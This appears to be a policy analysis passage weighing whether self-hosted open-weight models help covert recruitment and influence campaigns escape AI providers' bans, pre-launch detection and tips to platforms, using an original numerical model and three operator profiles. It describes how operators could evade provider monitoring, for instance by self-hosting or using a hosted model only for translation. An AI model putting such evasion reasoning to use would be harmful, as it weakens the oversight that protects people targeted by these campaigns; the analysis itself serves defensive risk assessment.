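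Kapoor and colleagues judged that open image models pose a considerable marginal risk of fake sexual images, because people can adapt them to depict a particular person and easily get around any guardrails. They judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security flaws, because attackers already had such tools and a closed provider might not be able to tell an attacker from a defender. Recruitment resembles the second example, since a provider often can't tell a covert recruiter from an employer. Kapoor and colleagues also warn against assuming that a closed model is safer without checking how well its safeguards work.

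The answer also depends on what self-hosting is compared with. A self-hosted model helps the courier campaign a great deal if the alternative is writing every message by hand, because one person can keep up a hundred conversations. It offers little over a hosted model except freedom from the provider.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI used a third baseline, the open and closed models that people could already use (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). It gave this comparison more weight than in earlier releases because a developer can do little once the weights are public. By that standard, one more open-weight model would barely help the courier campaign, since existing small models can already write job offers. But for a recruiter deciding whether to leave Claude, the relevant comparison is with a hosted model.

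Nobody has compared open-weight models with closed ones for recruitment, and such comparisons are rare elsewhere. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes the added risk of open-weight models as unclear. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that most evaluations don't systematically measure models against existing alternatives.

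### Two views of the provider's role

One view is that only the provider can stop a campaign before launch, because targets have not yet received any messages to report and the police have no hired couriers to stop. Anthropic comes closest to this view, and applies it well beyond influence operations. It points out that governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators have traditionally uncovered weapons programmes from recovered hardware and public sources, whereas a provider may see the design work. In biology, it expects AI companies to learn things about threats that even governments don't know, sometimes early enough for the police to act.

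The word "only" is too strong, since Anthropic claims just that it can often act early. Meta also stopped some frauds during preparation, though its evidence was mostly suspicious accounts, while a provider may have the whole plan.

The published recruitment cases are weaker evidence for early detection than they seem. In the Syrian operation, the dating apps and the cloned activist's account, the operators were already talking to people when Anthropic stopped them. OpenAI may have caught Nimbus Hub earlier, but it couldn't tell whether the offers had gone out. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that hosted use is safer.

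The opposing view is that distribution and human response limit campaigns, so where the model runs matters little. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, notes that propagandists often spend more on maintaining fake accounts than on writing posts. OpenAI reports that the people it catches "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and don't gain new offensive abilities from its models. In Anthropic's influence cases, the operations with the largest genuine audiences were carried by state radio, television and other state media, and a better or more private model would not have given the others that distribution.

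*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) builds the same idea into a simulation with up to 100,000 artificial agents. A post can change a simulated civilian's beliefs only after it becomes visible to the civilian and the civilian encounters it, and even then a fixed rule may leave those beliefs unchanged. This is a reasonable way to represent a campaign, but it is an assumption, and the paper doesn't estimate real-world persuasion.

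Most of the evidence for this second view comes from propaganda, which needs an audience, whereas someone recruiting informants may need only five people. Even someone who agrees that accounts and replies are the main limits can think the provider is important. A provider that catches a campaign before launch stops it before those limits matter, and its tips can help the platform close more accounts. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how often providers do either.

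### A simple model of bans

The following model is original and doesn't come from any of the sources. It treats a campaign as alternating between running and rebuilding. While the campaign runs, the provider bans it at a rate of *a* times per day, and each ban costs *d* days. The platform bans it at a rate of *b* times per day, and each of those bans costs *e* days. For every day of running, the campaign therefore loses *ad* days to the provider and *be* days to the platform:

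running share = 1 / (1 + ad + be)

Suppose the provider bans the courier campaign once every 30 days it runs, and the operator needs three days to regain access. Suppose also that the platform bans it once every ten days it runs, and the operator needs five days to replace the accounts and find the targets again. All four numbers are illustrative, though the three days roughly fit the operator of the virology platform, who was back on Claude within days.

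With a hosted model: 1 / (1 + 3/30 + 5/10) = 0.625

With a self-hosted model: 1 / (1 + 5/10) ≈ 0.667

Self-hosting therefore gives the campaign about 7% more running time. Over six months, that is 120 days instead of about 112. The operator would lose the whole benefit by spending more than 11 days getting the new model to work.

The gain is small partly because the platform already interrupts the campaign often. Avoiding the provider's bans increases running time by *ad* / (1 + *be*), so the benefit shrinks as the platform disrupts the campaign more. The increase would be 10% if the platform never banned the campaign and 5% if it banned it every five days.

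The model probably still overestimates how much provider bans disrupt a campaign compared with platform bans, because the operator can still reach recruits during a provider ban but may be unable to after a platform ban.

### Adding pre-launch detection and tips

Now suppose the provider also has a 30% chance of discovering the campaign before launch, and that a campaign caught this way never runs. The expected activity of the hosted campaign, meaning its running share multiplied by its chance of launching, falls to 0.44:

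0.7 × 0.625 ≈ 0.44

The self-hosted campaign avoids this risk and stays at 0.667, so the gain from self-hosting rises from 7% to 52%.

Some of the platform's bans may also depend on the provider's tips. If the platform bans the campaign only once every 12 days without them, the self-hosted campaign's running share rises to 0.706:

1 / (1 + 5/12) ≈ 0.706

| What the provider does | Expected activity, hosted | Expected activity, self-hosted | Gain from self-hosting |
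|---|---|---|---|
| Bans running campaigns | 0.625 | 0.667 | 7% |
| Also catches 30% before launch | 0.44 | 0.667 | 52% |
| Also sends tips to the platform | 0.44 | 0.706 | 61% |

Taken separately, avoiding ordinary bans gains the operator about 7%, avoiding pre-launch detection 43%, and depriving the platform of tips 6%. These gains compound to the total of 61%. Ordinary bans would have to come about every five days, instead of once a month, to hinder the operator as much as a 30% chance of pre-launch detection.

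In this example, tips matter about as much as ordinary bans, but they could matter far more. If losing the tips halved the platform's bans, to one every 20 days, the campaign would gain 20% more running time from that loss alone. No company has published the share of campaigns it catches before launch or the share of a platform's bans that depend on a provider's tips.

The large effect of pre-launch detection depends on the assumption that the operator gives up. Operators who return after other bans suggest that many would not. A recruiter caught before launch may even find it easier to start again than one caught later, since no recruits know the delivery firm's name yet and the operator can change everything. Suppose that being caught costs 30 days of a planned six months. The hosted campaign's expected activity is then 0.59, and the gain from self-hosting, before counting tips, is only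 12%:

0.625 × (1 − 0.3 × 30/180) ≈ 0.59

0.667 / 0.59 ≈ 1.12

Pre-launch detection therefore does lasting damage mainly when it identifies the operator or persuades them to stop.

An operator can self-host and still face this risk. Anthropic found a China-based defence researcher who used Claude to write targeting software and connected it to a self-hosted model on an internal network. If the courier campaign ran its chats on a home computer and planned everything with Claude, it would avoid interruptions to the chats but still face the 30% risk of discovery before launch. If tips did not change, it would gain only the original 7%.

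### How good does the self-hosted model have to be?

Extra running time is worth less if the new model recruits fewer people. In the example with all three effects, self-hosting pays as long as the model recruits at least 62% as well per conversation:

0.4375 / 0.706 ≈ 0.62

If the hosted model recruits one person in 50, the self-hosted one must recruit at least one in 81 for the campaign to do as well by self-hosting. If the provider added no friction beyond ordinary bans, the self-hosted model would have to be about 94% as good, so a small loss of quality would cancel the benefit.

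The persuasion experiments suggest that a small model might pass the lower threshold, since the small Llama model, before any special training, had roughly 67% of the persuasive effect of one version of GPT-4o. The ratio for recruitment could be quite different.

Musser made a similar comparison for propaganda, assuming that a worker needs between half an hour and two hours to get around each detection. In that model, the operator prefers a hosted model only while the expected cost of detection is lower than the extra cost of sorting through an open model's poorer output. For a campaign of ten million posts, ideal monitoring could cost the operator between about $1 million and $3.5 million if the only alternative was writing by hand. That cost fell to less than $250,000 if the operator could switch to an open model 90% as reliable.

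The same limit applies to recruitment. If a self-hosted model recruits 90% as well as Claude, an operator who switches to it in time can limit the courier campaign's losses from stricter monitoring to about 10%. Better open-weight models therefore weaken the provider's influence even over recruiters who still use Claude.

Operators who could self-host may not switch. Musser estimated that paying $600 to adapt an open model would be worthwhile only above about 130,000 outputs (plausible range 38,000 to 420,000), assuming a similarly capable hosted model and a 0.1% chance of detection per output. At 800 messages a day, the courier campaign would reach 130,000 in a little over five months. Musser also suspected that propagandists often choose whatever is easiest to adopt, even when it costs more. That may partly explain why the known recruiters used Claude and ChatGPT.

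These estimates are from 2023 and use wages reported for Russian propaganda workers. They count only the cost of producing text, so they leave out any recruits lost during an interruption.

### A state, a scam firm and a lone operator

The next table varies the inputs for three kinds of operator. These inputs are guesses based loosely on the published cases, so the differences between columns matter more than the exact results.

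| | State service | Scam firm | Lone operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider bans | Every 60 days, costing 1 day | Every 10 days, costing 1 day | Every 30 days, costing 14 days |
| Platform bans | Every 20 days, costing 5 days | Every 5 days, costing 2 days | Every 10 days, costing 10 days |
| Chance of being caught before launch | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Platform bans without tips | Every 30 days | No change | No change |
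| Expected activity, hosted | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Expected activity, self-hosted | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Gain from avoiding provider bans alone | 1% | 7% | 23% |
| Total gain | 55% | 19% | 37% |
| Quality the self-hosted model needs | 64% | 84% | 73% |

The state service has spare accounts, so an ordinary ban hardly affects it. Self-hosting helps it almost entirely by hiding its plans and depriving the platform of tips. Those plans are likely to be incriminating, as the ranked list of targets was in Syria. The tips matter because a campaign that contacts few people gives the platform little other evidence.

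But the state could also hide its plans without buying hardware, by drawing up the list by hand and using Claude only for translation. And a state is unlikely to give up after one failure. If being caught before launch only delayed it by 30 days in six months, its gain would fall from 55% to 14%.

The scam firm loses accounts often but replaces them quickly. It follows an established script and may use the model mostly for translation, which leaves little for the provider to notice before launch. Because the firm contacts so many people, the platform can probably find it without the provider's tips. Self-hosting would gain the firm only 19%, so it would be worse off if the new model won over fewer than 84% as many people as the old one.

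The lone operator benefits most from avoiding ordinary bans, because replacing a banned chatbot account takes them two weeks. However, someone who needs that long to replace an account may also need a long time to set up a server. If setup took one month of a six-month campaign, the gain would fall from 37% to 14%. Having a friend who could install the model in an afternoon would help this operator more than a better graphics card.

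### Public networks and encrypted messaging

The choice of platform changes the percentage gain less than one might expect. Suppose the courier campaign uses an encrypted messaging service that bans it once every 30 days, or once every 60 without the provider's tips. Each ban still sets the campaign back five days, and the provider behaves as before.

| | Public network | Encrypted messaging |
|---|---|---|
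| Expected activity, hosted | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Expected activity, self-hosted | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Gain from self-hosting | 61% | 67% |
| Time a self-hosted campaign loses to platform bans | 29% | 8% |

The gains are similar because most of each comes from avoiding pre-launch detection. After moving to self-hosting, the campaign on the public network still spends 29% of its time rebuilding, compared with 8% for the one on the encrypted service. Self-hosting is therefore more worrying on an encrypted service, where little else interrupts the campaign, even though the percentage gain is only slightly larger.

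Thirty days between bans is a plausible guess for a small campaign whose recruits have no complaint, but it would be far too long for a scam centre, which is much easier to detect. The figures for a public network may be more accurate for a scam centre, even on WhatsApp.

### Effects outside the model

A provider's records could help convict an operator, which would end the campaign rather than interrupt it as a ban does. If such records added a 2% chance of arrest each month, expected activity over six months would fall by about 6%. That is nearly as much as the operator in the first example gains by self-hosting to avoid ordinary bans. But 2% may be too high, because none of the published arrests of recruits clearly depended on an AI provider's evidence. The calculation also leaves out the prison sentence, which would presumably matter more to the operator than the lost weeks of activity.

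The model also leaves out the loss of a front organization when a provider names it publicly, as OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) named the International Burke Institute. Replacing such a front means inventing a new name, website and staff, which may take much longer than replacing a ChatGPT account. A self-hosting operator avoids this loss only if no platform or researcher names the front instead.

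Finally, the model covers only people who have already decided to run a campaign. Others may never start one because they fear a provider will identify them. If self-hosting reassures them, the number of campaigns could grow even if each campaign gains very little running time. Nobody knows how many people this fear deters now, and neither bans nor threat reports can show it.
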